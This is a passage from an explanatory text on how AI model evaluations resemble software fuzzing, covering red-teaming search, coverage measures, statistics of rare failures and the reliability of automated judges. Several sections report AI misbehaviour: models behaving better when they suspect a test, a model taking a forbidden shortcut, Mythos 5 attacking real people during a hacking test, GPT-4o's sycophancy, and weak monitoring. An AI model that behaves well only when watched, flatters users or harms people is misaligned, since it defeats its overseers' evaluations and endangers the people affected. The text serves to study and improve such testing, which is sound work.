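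The agent's rate of bad ideas before filtering affects the cost of the search, although developers who receive a report with a working demonstration may not care about it. The rate matters most for logic bugs whose rules are unclear, because a person has to judge each one. Faisal reports that Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers, isn't a Rust expert and asked developers who knew the language to check the five-line program before he filed it. He is holding back other possible Rust bugs until someone has checked them, to avoid flooding the project with poor reports.

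## Whether tests of AI models reach the behaviour that matters

Developers search for bad behaviour in AI models much as fuzzers search for crashes. In automated red-teaming, a program writes prompts, sends them to a model, scores the replies and uses the scores to choose the next prompts. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe one such system, whose parts match those of a fuzzer:

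| Part | In fuzzing | In red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | a few valid files | prompts that people collected for each kind of failure |
| Generator | random mutations | a language model that writes variations on the prompts |
| Target | the program under test | the model under test |
| Oracle | crash detection or a sanitizer | a judge that scores each reply for signs of failure |
| Feedback | keep inputs that reach new edges | keep prompts that raise the judge's score or differ from earlier ones |

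The search seems to work. With the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the system found 47 failures, the next-best automated method found 23, and human experts found 12.

Coverage guides the fuzzer AFL and doesn't depend on its oracle, so AFL can move towards a fault that the oracle wouldn't recognise. But a red-teaming system gets much of its guidance from the judge. If the judge gives a low score to some kind of bad reply, the system misses that failure and is also less likely to explore similar prompts.

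Models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good reply on one run and a bad one on another. A single good reply therefore doesn't show that a model is reliable even on that prompt.

### What coverage could mean for a model

Line coverage is almost useless for testing a language model's behaviour, because the program that runs the model is mostly a series of multiplications and additions, and nearly any prompt runs nearly all of it. The behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training, so there is usually no faulty line for a test to reach. Reaching a fault and triggering it therefore become a single step, in which a prompt either brings out the bad behaviour or doesn't.

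Researchers have therefore looked for something else to count. A neural network consists of many small units, or neurons, each of which outputs a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output reaches a chosen threshold on at least one test:

neuron coverage = neurons that reached the threshold / all neurons

Suppose a network has four neurons, and a neuron counts as covered once its output reaches 0.5. One prompt produces the outputs 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and another produces 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Together they cover the first three neurons, so coverage is 75%.

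Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 as part of DeepXplore, a system for testing neural networks. In 2020, Harel-Canada and co-authors found that increasing neuron coverage led to test sets that exposed fewer defects and whose inputs were less natural.

Most of this early work was about networks that classify images. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tried neuron coverage and several newer versions of it on language models, including ones from the GPT-2, LLaMa and T5 families. Inputs that cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. If coverage were a good guide to failures, the difference should be larger, because error-causing inputs would activate parts of the network that other inputs don't. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the extra coverage came from the inputs being new, whether or not they caused errors.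 Using coverage to guide the search produced less than 5% more error-causing inputs.

The measures were better at distinguishing varied test sets from repetitive ones, which they did in most of the 33 set-ups. That could help a tester avoid repetitive questions. But these models are much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and outsiders can't measure neuron coverage on a closed model because they can't see its neurons.

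An inactive neuron is also weaker evidence of a gap in the tests than a line of code that never ran. Each neuron takes part in many behaviours, and a harmful reply may use the same neurons as a harmless one in a different combination. Tests could therefore activate every neuron without triggering the harmful reply.

### Six categories, six prompts

A simpler approach is to list the kinds of failure that matter and check that the tests include each one. Wei and colleagues use six categories, including leaking data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming. Their system counts a category as covered once at least one prompt gets a score above that category's threshold:

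category coverage = categories with at least one score above the threshold / all categories

Six prompts that each make the model fail in a different category therefore give a coverage of six out of six. One prompt could be enough, since the judge scores every reply in all six categories. A model that never fails would have a coverage of zero even after a million prompts, so a low figure doesn't show whether the model is safe or the test missed its failures.

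Other testers might count a category as covered once they have tried a prompt from it. That avoids the problem with safe models, but six prompts, one from each category, still give the same full coverage as 6,000. If 1% of the prompts in a category would trigger a failure, one prompt chosen at random from it has a 1% chance of revealing the failure, while 1,000 chosen independently have a more than 99.99% chance.

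Wei and colleagues use this number to stop the search from using its whole budget on one kind of failure, and they separately require the prompts to differ from each other. Used this way, category coverage is a reasonable minimum, like checking that every function in a program has at least one test.

A map of behaviour divides the possibilities more finely. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, scored prompts on two features of their wording, such as how direct the request was. They divided each scale into 25 steps, which gave a grid of 625 cells. Their program made 15,000 attempts to fill the grid, starting from 100 seed prompts. In each cell it kept the prompt that led to the worst reply so far, as judged by two language models on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a score above 0.5 as a failure:

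| Model | Cells filled | Cells with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 |

GPT-5-Mini had the highest coverage but no failures, so coverage of the grid can't stand in for the number of failures found. Coverage doesn't rank search methods reliably either. On GPT-OSS-20B, another method with the same budget filled 395 cells but found failures in only 73, half as many as the method that filled 227 cells.

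A filled cell may also have had little testing. GPT-5-Mini's filled cells got about 33 attempts each on average. If one in 1,000 prompts in a cell would cause a failure, 33 random prompts from it would miss the failure about 97% of the time. The result also depends on the threshold the researchers chose for failure. GPT-5-Mini's cells had an average score of 0.47 and a maximum of 0.50, so at least two-fifths of them would have counted as failures with a threshold of 0.45.

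The grid sorts prompts by only two features, so prompts about completely different subjects can share a cell, just as AFL treats withdrawals of 50 and 99 alike. All of the tests were single questions, so they couldn't reveal a failure that appears only after a long conversation.

### How easily tests miss a rare failure

Suppose a model fails in one conversation in 10,000. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all miss a failure with probability p is

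(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails in an average of one in 10,000 conversations, a developer who runs 10,000 independent test conversations has a 37% chance of seeing no failures (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If people then had a million conversations a day with the model, it would fail about 100 times a day.

The same formula gives a limit on the failure rate after a clean result. To find the rate at which n tests would all pass only 5% of the time, set (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and take logarithms:

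n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to eight sets of test prompts. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight has 2,100. The table shows how often tests of various sizes would miss a failure completely:

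| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Existing test sets can therefore rule out common failures but not rare ones. Fuzzers also need many tests to find rare failures, but they can run 10,000 in seconds.

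The true picture is usually worse than the table shows, because test prompts are rarely independent. Authors often write them from templates, and a model that handles one prompt from a template well will probably handle the others well too. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

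Repeated replies to one prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur discusses the published results for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The testers sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, and the model gave a harmful reply to four of the prompts. One of those four led to problematic replies in about half of its samples. The results don't include the number of harmful replies among all 1,640, which would be closer to what users would experience.

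### What a clean result says about real use

The rule of three applies only to inputs like the ones tested. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only in conversations of more than 100 messages, and every test is a single question. A million tests without a failure would put the failure rate for single questions below 3 in a million, but would set no limit on the rate for long conversations.

Kaur compared two sets of test prompts with 9,089 real questions that people asked chatbots. By a standard measure of similarity in wording, the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. A clean result on these prompts therefore doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. The difference isn't necessarily a flaw, because the designers wanted the prompts to resemble attacks, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks for comparison.

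Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model's failure rate is p or half that. After n clean tests, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 tests, this is about 0.07 when p is 1%, so the odds fall by a factor of 14. When p is 0.1%, it is 0.77, and the odds fall by less than a quarter. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 tests when p is 1% and about 46,000 when p is 0.01%. Kaur argues that for the rarest harms, developers should stop asking for larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

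A skilled search that finds nothing may provide some evidence that a model is acceptable. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would lower the odds by only a third. A high success rate against unsafe models therefore doesn't make a campaign informative unless it succeeds much less often against acceptable ones.

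To measure the first percentage, testers need a model that they know has the problem, just as mutation testing needs planted faults. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. Testers therefore can't use the rule of three to conclude from 15,000 unsuccessful attempts by a search program that the failure rate is less than 1 in 5,000.

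### Estimating a rate too low to sample

Random sampling gives a failure rate but rarely finds rare failures, while a search finds them but gives no rate. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, combine the two with a method that engineers use to estimate the chance that a structure will collapse. One behaviour they studied was replying at absurd length, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

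1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each reply.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest replies. The shortest of these replies sets a threshold that about one random prompt in ten reaches.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that takes the reply back below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the replies reach the target length.

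Each new threshold divides the probability by ten. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last group reached the target of 20,000. The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000, and it took 3,700 queries. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one reply that long on average, and none 29% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was about 1 in 76.

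In four comparisons with ordinary sampling, the method gave similar estimates, but none involved a probability as low as the one for Sonnet. The prompts were strings of about 40 tokens that a program derived from random numbers using a small language model, so the figures also aren't rates for real use. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model, some estimates changed by a factor of up to 100.

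An overlong reply wastes money but is rarely dangerous, and the method may be harder to apply to serious harms. It needs a score that rises gradually, as reply length does, so that each group of prompts gets closer to the target. AFL likewise found the letters RIFF one at a time because each correct letter counted as progress. If a model fails only when a user mentions one particular date, no prompt gets partway to the failure, so the score can't guide the search.

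Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by simulating conversations like those of real users. The realistic prompts make the tests more representative, but the estimates still become unreliable when failures are rare enough.

### Models that suspect a test

This arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in an identical conversation with a user. Ordinary programs usually do. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars was an exception, since it detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted, but engineers had to write that behaviour in. A language model can infer from a prompt that it is probably in a test, and may behave better as a result without anyone having planned it.

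If a model misbehaves only when it isn't being tested, even a perfect judge would see only good behaviour and correctly pass it. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model could look harmless in evaluations and act differently once people are using it.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release and presents its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The figure doesn't show how often the model decided that it was in a test, or whether it behaved differently as a result.

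As a worst case, suppose a model considers that it might be in a test during 96% of tests but never in real use, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only about 400 of 10,000 tests would then show how it behaves in real use. Those 400 would have about a 67% chance of missing a failure that occurs 1 time in 1,000, whereas 10,000 such tests would almost never miss it. The danger comes from the model distinguishing tests from real use. If it had the same suspicion in 96% of real conversations, it would behave well in those too, and the tests would be accurate.

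Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal state, and in 43% of the transcripts they linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic said little about how the choices changed. The awareness might have made the model more honest, more cautious or just more careful with formatting.

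*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). A test of ten runs would miss the problem about 2% of the time at the 34% rate, but 48% of the time at the 7% rate. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work and a single task.

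Other researchers have directly changed a model's awareness of being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research describes removing thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning. The model then did more harmful things covertly, and adding such thoughts had the opposite effect. Ivanov quotes a report that bad behaviour rose moderately when Anthropic suppressed one of a model's internal signals of being in a test. These experiments are better evidence than counts of how often a model mentions tests, because they change the model's awareness and observe what follows. But interfering with a model's internal workings may also affect its behaviour in other ways.

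Searching a model's output for suspicion misses some affected tests, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its risk assessment.

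Awareness of a test can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise treating such an attack as important evidence of a failure even if the model thought nobody would get hurt.

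## Whether tests of AI models recognise the failures they produce

A test can bring out bad behaviour and still pass the model if the person or program checking the reply accepts it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of problems their own tests had missed.

### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company noticed the problem within days and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

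The update had already gone through several checks:

| Check | What decided the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared sets of prompts on maths, coding, personality and other subjects | scores on each set | generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version | thumbs up or down, preferences and usage | users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | the testers' own impressions | some thought it felt slightly off |

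The A/B test almost certainly produced sycophantic replies, since they were obvious soon after the release. But the test used users' approval as its oracle, and flattery tends to win approval. Adding more users would only have made the wrong result look more certain.

The same signal had also entered the model's training, through a new reward based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Training and testing therefore shared a mistake, much as code and its test do when a language model reads faulty code and writes a test that expects the faulty answer.

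It's less clear why the prepared prompts missed the sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for it, so flattery could have appeared in other tests without lowering any score. But many of the prompts may never have triggered it, because tasks such as maths problems offer little opportunity for flattery.

The expert testers came closest to recognising the failure, although some of them were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the good numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

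### Errors that the model repaired

Anthropic's problem was in the systems that run its models. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, gives the company's account of three faults that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025:

- Anthropic's routing software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load, it affected 16% in the worst hour.
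- A configuration mistake occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely. An English reply could suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a piece of code could contain a syntax error.
- A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely next token from the list that the model chose from. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

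Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline in Claude's quality. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company identified the faults only after many complaints from users. One reason the evaluations missed the decline, according to a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, is that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes".

A strange token puts the reply into a wrong state. If the model then corrects itself and the evaluation scores only the final answer, the evaluation misses the error. The same kind of masking occurs in the withdrawal check, where the limit can hide a wrong comparison.

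A rough calculation shows when this recovery would matter. Suppose a model normally gets 80% on a test of 1,000 questions. Chance alone moves that score by about 1.3 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000)). A fault that ruined 0.8% of the answers would lower the score by only 0.6 points, so the test would probably miss it even if the model never recovered. A fault that hit 16% of the answers would lower the score by about 13 points without recovery, far more than chance would explain. But if the model recovered nine times out of ten, the drop would be 1.3 points, which could be chance. So recovery may explain why nobody noticed the faults at their worst, but it isn't needed to explain why a fault affecting 0.8% of answers went unnoticed.

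The evaluations may also have missed the routing fault because they never reached it. Anthropic later said it would run evaluations continuously on the live service to catch such faults, which suggests that many of the earlier evaluations had bypassed the faulty router.

An ordinary software test might have caught the compiler bug without judging any text. The affected operation was a fast approximation that could be wrong about the least likely tokens but should never have dropped the most likely one. A test could have compared its results with the exact calculation, which is a form of differential testing. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who was struck by the "apparent absence of unit tests" and by Anthropic's plan to rely more on evaluations. But a unit test could also have missed this bug, because it came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers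 had turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two changes that the company's tests missed for different reasons. One was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead it deleted the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, probably because few of them involved a session idle that long.

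The other change was an instruction to the model to keep its final replies under 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

The company later asked two models to review the code behind the first bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. Reading the code could therefore reveal a fault that the tests had not triggered, although this was a single case and the reviewers knew a bug was there.

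### How often judges agree with people

Developers can't read every reply in a large test, so they often have another model, called a judge, grade the replies. Studies have found very different levels of agreement between judge models and people.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, report some of the best results. They tried 37 general-purpose models as judges on up to 534 items, which covered harmful advice, malicious code, factual accuracy and other subjects. One person had labelled every item. The researchers scored the judges with a measure called F₁:

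F₁ = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed failures)

A perfect judge scores 1. GPT-4o reached 0.96 when told to reason step by step, and several open models also did well. Models built specifically to filter or assess text did worse on average than a small general-purpose model. Asking a judge to review its own verdict usually made the results worse.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about tests that use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The study worked as follows:

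1. The researchers took 100 harmful requests and used five methods of attack to put them to four open models.
2. A judge called StrongREJECT scored every reply, and the researchers kept only those that it flagged as harmful.
3. People rated 6,642 of the flagged replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.
4. The researchers compared the human ratings with the verdicts of four other judges, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for the main comparison.

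The four judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time on such a balanced set. One judge was correct on only 45% of one model's replies to plain harmful requests.

Most of the evidence in this study concerns false alarms. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong. (The paper gives the two percentages the other way round, but its statement that higher ratings were rarer fits the counts.) Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT passed, so the study can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

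False alarms can make an attack look more effective than it is. One of the five methods, Best-of-N, randomly changes characters in a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. Researchers usually count the attack as successful if the judge flags even one reply. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 tries, so the attack would be counted as successful even if the model gave only harmless replies. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards.

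The two studies conflict less than they seem to. *A Coin Flip for Safety* discarded every reply that its first judge considered safe, including most of the obvious refusals, which other judges would also have classified correctly. The judges' near-chance accuracy on the remaining replies therefore doesn't show that they were near chance overall. The four judges were also specialised safety models, which did poorly in Biskupski and Kleber's study as well. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, which may be better judges.

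Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Three of the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on replies that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, their accuracy on those replies would have been about the same as their overall accuracy. Knight and Leveson found the same problem in programs that students had written independently.

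### What a judge's errors do when failures are rare

Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead if most replies are acceptable. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable replies it flags.

Suppose a model fails in 1% of 10,000 transcripts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

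| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable replies | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags, about one in seven, are correct. The measured failure rate is 5.75%, almost six times the true rate, yet the judge still misses 20 failures.

Judges with excellent scores have the same problem. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad replies, a judge with 96% sensitivity and a 4% false-alarm rate has an F₁ of 0.96, like GPT-4o's best result. On these 10,000 transcripts, the same judge would raise 96 correct flags and 396 false ones, and its F₁ would fall to 0.32. A high score on a balanced test therefore doesn't show how trustworthy a judge's flags will be in practice.

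A developer who knows both error rates can correct the overall figure. If p is the true failure rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the judge will flag a share m of the replies:

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is the true rate of 1%.

The correction works only if the error rates are accurate. This table shows what happens when a developer sees the same 5.75% but assumes different values:

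| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 4% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 6% | −0.3% |

An error of 20 points in the judge's sensitivity changes the estimated failure rate modestly, but an error of one point in its false-alarm rate either more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible. To measure a 5% false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.2 points, people would have to label roughly 12,000 acceptable replies, more than the whole test contains. When failures are this rare, a judge is more useful for choosing which transcripts people should read than for estimating a rate.

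Removing the false alarms takes fairly little work. Someone who reads all 575 flagged transcripts will find the 80 real failures, assuming they recognise them. The 20 failures the judge missed are much harder to find, because they are among the 9,425 transcripts it passed. A reviewer who read 500 of those at random would find none of the 20 about a third of the time.

A judge's misses may also be concentrated in one kind of failure. A judge that missed one failure in five at random would soon catch a model that kept making the same mistake. But a judge based on users' approval would probably catch every threat and miss every case of flattery. Running more tests would then produce more flattery, and the judge would flag none of it.

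Testers can get some idea of a judge's sensitivity by checking whether it detects failures they already know about. For example, Anthropic searched past transcripts after four incidents in which Claude had access to the open internet during hacking tests, when it should have had none. An initial scan looked for signs such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan selected. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

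Four successes are weak evidence, though. A search that caught 70% of such incidents would find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and one that caught half would find them all about 6% of the time. If the people who designed the search already knew about the four, it may also be better at finding those than unknown ones. And Claude never saw the transcript of any incident that left none of the signs the first scan looked for.

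### Faulty answer keys

Many tests avoid judges by comparing each reply with a prepared answer or running a fixed set of checks. This works only if the answers and checks are right.

SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, gives models real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on their solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Many of the tests that OpenAI audited raised false alarms by rejecting correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems during training, which can hide failures because a model may remember a solution it couldn't have worked out.

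Human experts also make mistakes in answer keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 right. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions.

This problem grows as models improve. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 answers in an answer key are wrong, and a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model that is right 60% of the time would have 424 answers marked wrong, of which 24 (6%) would really be right. A model that is right 98% of the time would have about 59 marked wrong, of which about 39 (66%) would really be right.

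Faulty test items can also make an effect appear where none exists. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) set out to measure how well three LLM judges could tell a correct answer from a false one in Turkish and English. A language model wrote the false Turkish answers. One judge, GLM, chose the correct answer 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish.

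The gap came from a software setting and disappeared when Ballı corrected it. The software had limited the first writer model to five tokens per answer, a limit meant for the judges, who only had to reply "A" or "B". GLM had therefore been comparing answers cut to a few words. The gap had seemed real because it appeared with 50 items and persisted with 500. It also went away when a different model wrote the answers, which seemed to point to an interaction between the writer and the judge, and Ballı had even worked out a mechanism for it.

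Collecting more data had only narrowed the margin of error around a meaningless number. Ballı found the fault by reading the answers, and recommends reading 15 to 20 from each source before calculating anything. Some test designs also allow an automatic check. In a second experiment, Ballı made false sentences by changing a number in true ones, but deliberately left 20 of the 50 unchanged. Comparing each sentence with its original found all 20, because a false version should never be identical to the true one.

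### Disagreement over what counts as a failure

Sometimes the judge and the answer key both work as intended, but people disagree about the rule. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish between a judge and the criterion it is supposed to apply. The judge may apply the criterion badly, which testers can measure by comparing its verdicts with an expert's, or the criterion itself may be wrong. Their deliberately silly example defines bad behaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus", a rule that a judge could apply perfectly and still be useless.

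Real criteria can be questionable in less obvious ways. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreaking studies treat safety as refusing harmful requests, although researchers increasingly question this. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Someone who cares only about practical danger would count fewer failures in the same replies, and might agree with some of the judges' verdicts that the study counted as mistakes.

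How testers combine results can matter just as much. Suppose an attack works on 1% of attempts, and testers make 100 independent attempts at each request. The average success rate is 1%, but if testers count a request as broken after any success, the rate is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Both figures are correct, but comparing one model's 1% with another's 63% would be meaningless.

Disagreement seems to be greater in areas where a good reply involves more than refusing. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to judge replies to two kinds of request. One kind concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance and automated decisions such as hiring. The other concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. These are the results for whether the English replies were safe:

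| Subject | Raw agreement between judges | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated advice and automated decisions | 74% | −0.04 |
| Violence and similar subjects | 92% | 0.60 |

Krippendorff's α corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 when judges agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Without this correction, two judges who each called 95% of replies safe at random would appear to agree well, because their verdicts would match about 90% of the time. On regulated advice, one judge's verdict was essentially no help in predicting another's.

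One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The other judges generally accepted it. More accurate reading wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because someone has to decide what the model is supposed to do, as with the Easter function in the Python library.

The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right or how many of the errors were false alarms. But the researchers read some of the verdicts and found that a single judge could be inconsistent. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked a reply unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings, but marked the English original, which also lacked them, safe. This judge was generally better at detecting what a reply contained than what it left out. That weakness would tend to make it miss failures caused by omissions, such as a missing warning.

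Companies and their customers can disagree as well. Another of the changes to Claude Code in 2026 reduced how long the model thought by default. Anthropic's tests correctly showed that this made results slightly worse and waits much shorter, which the company considered a good trade. Many users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later.

### Whether the methods would notice a higher risk

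AI companies also use tests to argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and outsiders have begun to check those arguments. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It also reviewed the company's case about the risks of models automating research and development. It issued a second version of each review to account for Anthropic's revisions.

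In October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

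That doubt limits how much anyone can learn from the low estimate. A low estimate, like a red-teaming campaign that finds nothing, is reassuring only if the same methods would probably have produced a higher estimate for a more dangerous model.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's main reason for accepting the low estimate will become less reassuring as models become more capable, even if the test results stay the same.

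## What stronger oracles for AI behaviour look like

Often nobody can say in advance what an AI model's output should be, a problem Weyuker described in 1982. Several remedies for ordinary programs also work on models. Most make bad behaviour easier to recognise, and some also help trigger it.

### Checking whether answers agree

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for ways to test models that are better at a task than any person. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, whatever Argentina's real chances are, because a team can't win without getting through the group stage.

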